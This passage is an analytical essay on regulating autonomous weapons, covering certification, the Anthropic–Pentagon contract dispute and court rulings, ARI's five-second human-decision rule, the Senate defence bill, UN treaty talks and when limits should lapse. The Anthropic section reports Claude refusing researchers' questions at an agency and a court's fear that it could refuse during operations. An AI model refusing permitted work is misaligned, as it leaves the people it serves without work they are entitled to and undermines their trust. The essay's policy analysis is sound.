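Waiting for better evidence can also lead to deaths. Suppose that an enemy fires 100 missiles at a base. The defending battery stops 80 if the crew must approve each shot and 95 in automatic mode. If each missile that gets through kills four people, automatic mode saves 60 lives. It would have to shoot down 30 more friendly two-seat aircraft, killing both airmen each time, to cancel that benefit. If the enemy fires only two missiles, automatic mode saves 1.2 lives on average, and a single extra shootdown that kills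 both airmen makes it the worse choice. Whether to permit automatic mode therefore depends partly on how many missiles the enemy is likely to fire.

### Certification instead of a ban

Cummings places AI systems on a chart according to how much harm they could do and how much their output varies for the same input. Robot vacuum cleaners are near the bottom, self-driving cars are near the top right, and weapons that use generative AI are in the top right corner. The ranking by possible harm is sensible, but software can give the same output every time and still be unreliable.

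She nevertheless opposes a general ban on AI in weapons. Her best reason is that the same software runs smart-home devices and plans airliner routes, so governments can't keep militaries from getting it. She also points out that several major military powers have never joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines.

States can ban one military use of a technology even if civilians use it widely. Lasers are in supermarket scanners, yet an international agreement restricts blinding laser weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) mentions. Checking compliance is harder. Inspectors can recognise a mine, but a drone that needs approval for each attack may be physically identical to one that doesn't.

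Domestic certification avoids that problem because an army can inspect its own software. The main objection is that the certifier usually works for the government that wants the weapon, and certification would be worth little if the certifier couldn't refuse approval.

She is stricter about generative AI, which she wants kept out of weapon control until researchers can predict its hallucinations. This restriction is compatible with opposing a general ban because it covers only one technique in one role. Armies would lose little, because narrower detectors and rule-based software can already guide missiles and drones.

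But much of her evidence comes from GPT-4, which newer models outperform. Her condition for ending the prohibition is also too demanding if it means predicting every error. A limit on how often the whole system attacks the wrong target would be easier to defend, and it would apply whether or not the software was generative.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025, Anthropic and three other American AI companies signed contracts with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million each, Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. During later negotiations, Anthropic asked to exclude two military uses of its Claude models, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that such surveillance would violate Americans' fundamental rights and that "today's frontier AI models" were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

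On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of that week to agree to let the Pentagon use Claude "for all lawful purposes" or risk losing its government contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*).

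The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that the military did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". He added that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. If the first statement was true, the two sides disagreed less about such weapons than about who should decide. Under a clause allowing every lawful use, the permitted uses would change whenever the law did, and Pentagon policy already permits some autonomous weapons after a review.

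His best argument is that elected governments, not suppliers, are accountable for wars. A commander also can't plan an operation around a tool whose maker may object halfway through. But a tool can be unfit for a lawful use, and its maker is often the first to know. Carmakers state which roads their driver-assistance systems are for, and after the Williston crash the NTSB faulted Autopilot's design for allowing uses that Tesla warned against. A supplier that states limits on a weapon's use and tries to enforce them is doing something similar.

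On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which barred its products from the department's supply chain. Anthropic sued over both designations and has so far won one case and lost the other.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation, but her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable, and he did not have to show that Anthropic meant any harm. Claude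 had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse during a real operation and that people could die as a result.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government dropped a claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also relied on the refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

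So both sides were arguing about reliability. Anthropic feared that its model would attack the wrong people, and the Pentagon feared that the model would not act when ordered. These are different errors, like false and missed detections, and making a model refuse less often may make it carry out more orders that it should have refused. The court's ruling is not evidence that Claude is reliable enough to fire a weapon, because the court did not have to decide that question.

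Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In October, seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that companies will stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted a rehearing because, since 2018, the full court had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not appear to have decided yet.

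Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk and that the military was not using Claude for war activities, according to a report reposted by Freedom Bunker as *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The same report says the military had used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

A company's refusal restricts only its own models. By May, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other companies, including Google and xAI, on its classified systems. OpenAI, however, says its contracts also rule out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon can accept this kind of limit from some suppliers. In its statement,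 OpenAI also says that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

### Five seconds for a human decision

ARI wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon can attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

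The five-second figure comes partly from driving research. ARI's sources include a 2017 laboratory study of how long drivers need to grasp a traffic scene in an automated car. ARI reports that people given less than about three seconds can't form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. It accepts that five seconds is a bare minimum and that operators would also need training and clear displays.

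The best reason for the rule is that it would make human approval the norm and require anyone who wants to remove that approval to justify the change. ARI also argues that Congress should act soon, because weapons gain supporters once they are in service and troops come to depend on them.

But the rule would probably not have prevented the accidents that ARI uses to argue for it. The exemption for urgent defence would presumably cover the Patriot. Even if it didn't, extra seconds help only if the operator has independent information to check. ARI puts the time in the Tornado case at under ten seconds, but the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired.

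The rule would mainly affect drones that search for their own targets. A Ukrainian pilot who picks a target on the screen before the radio link fails has already made the human decision. No human can approve a target for a drone searching beyond radio contact, so an army would need a waiver to use one. ARI itself calls jammed communications the strongest practical case for autonomy, and also the case where a mistake is hardest to stop. The rule's effect would depend largely on how freely commanders could grant waivers.

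ARI's second proposal, certification before purchase, may do more good. Suppliers would have to state what data they trained a system on, where it had been tested, how it was known to fail and what it should not be used for. A statement of unsuitable uses would have been useful for Maven before anyone applied it to Ukraine.

### The Senate's bill

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes new rules on autonomous weapons that the Senate Armed Services Committee put into its draft of the annual defence bill in June 2026. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also turn the Pentagon's existing review process into law and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid AI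 in nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

One provision, which closely resembles the rules for cars, would require the Pentagon to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This is probably the most useful lesson from the road, because the record would reveal faults that no test had found. Unlike NHTSA's reports, though, most of it would presumably stay secret, so outsiders could not use it to check the Pentagon's claims.

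The draft directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely follows a Democratic bill. The draft's weak point is enforcement. The office that would check whether weapons work against an adapting enemy has lost about half its staff, and the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

None of this is law yet. The full House had passed its own version by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), and negotiators were still working on a joint text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. They could remove any of these provisions, but the idea may then return in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Jack Reed, a sponsor of the bill behind the Senate text, is in line to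 chair the committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### The case for going faster

The administration thinks moving slowly is the greater danger. Its budget request includes $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. On 3 December, the Pentagon published a timetable for setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, though congressional support for it in the defence bill is doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

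The Senate Appropriations Committee shares some of this concern. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the "lagging pace" at which the military buys new technology and the military's slow use of lessons from modern battlefields. The war in Ukraine supports this view. Drones that resist jamming seem to hit their targets far more often than those that don't, and an army without them would lose soldiers while it waited for perfect evidence.

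Early use also produces evidence that no test range can, but only if someone records the failures and can act on them. Carmakers had to report crashes while they expanded, and regulators could order recalls. An army that bought faster, with fewer testers and no incident record, would take on the risks of early use without learning much from it. Urgency is also a strong argument for early use of a drone that an operator aims at a tank, but a weak one for software that recommends buildings to bomb on the first day of a war that the attacker has chosen to start.

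### A treaty, or something less

At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

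About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, and the convention's consensus rule lets a single country block a decision, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the Geneva result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

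The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Its case against unpredictable weapons is partly legal. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh expected civilian harm against the military gain. A commander can hardly do either without knowing what a weapon will hit, or when.

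A treaty could also protect people whose governments have no influence over the armies attacking them, which no American law would reliably do. But it may bind mainly the countries that were least likely to use such weapons. It would also need a workable definition of "unpredictable". No shell lands exactly where the gunner aims, so the treaty would have to set a permitted level of error, and testers would need a way to show that a weapon stays below it. Countries that can't agree on a ban might still agree on common tests, as Cummings suggests, but tests without a required result would not stop anyone from fielding an unreliable weapon.

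### Should the limit lapse when systems improve?

A limit that rests only on unreliability should lapse for a particular weapon in particular conditions once good evidence shows that the weapon is reliable enough in them. Anthropic's wording on weapons allows for this because it refers to today's models. Its objection to mass surveillance would still apply to better models, since a more accurate system would violate rights just as much. The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people. Better engineering could make a weapon predictable enough to avoid the first ban, but the second would still apply if the weapon targeted people.

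Anyone who wants a permanent ban therefore needs another reason, and there are several serious ones. The UN human rights office has raised concerns about who would be accountable for an unlawful attack, and warns that armed groups and criminals could acquire weapons that target people. Others object that fast exchanges between machines could start a war before anyone could intervene. The road record provides no evidence for these arguments, but they might justify a ban even on a weapon that never misidentified a target.

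An independent body should decide whether a system has improved, and it should set the required error rate before the tests begin. A supplier wants sales and an army wants the weapon, so either could otherwise look at the result first and then call it good enough.

Measuring the error rate per attack is not enough, because reliable weapons may make attacks more frequent. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a month and 2% hit the wrong target. New software halves the error rate to 1%, but it also finds targets so quickly that the army carries out 1,000 strikes a month. The number of strikes on the wrong target rises from two to ten a month. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the extra strikes achieve, which no test of the software can determine.

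Permission to use a weapon should also be able to lapse. A car certified for a city's streets will probably still suit them next year, but a drone's certificate may be out of date as soon as its software changes, its army moves to another region or the enemy finds a way to trick it. If permission had an expiry date, the army would have to produce new evidence to renew it. If permission were permanent, critics would have to prove that the weapon had become unsafe, and they are unlikely to see the records they would need.
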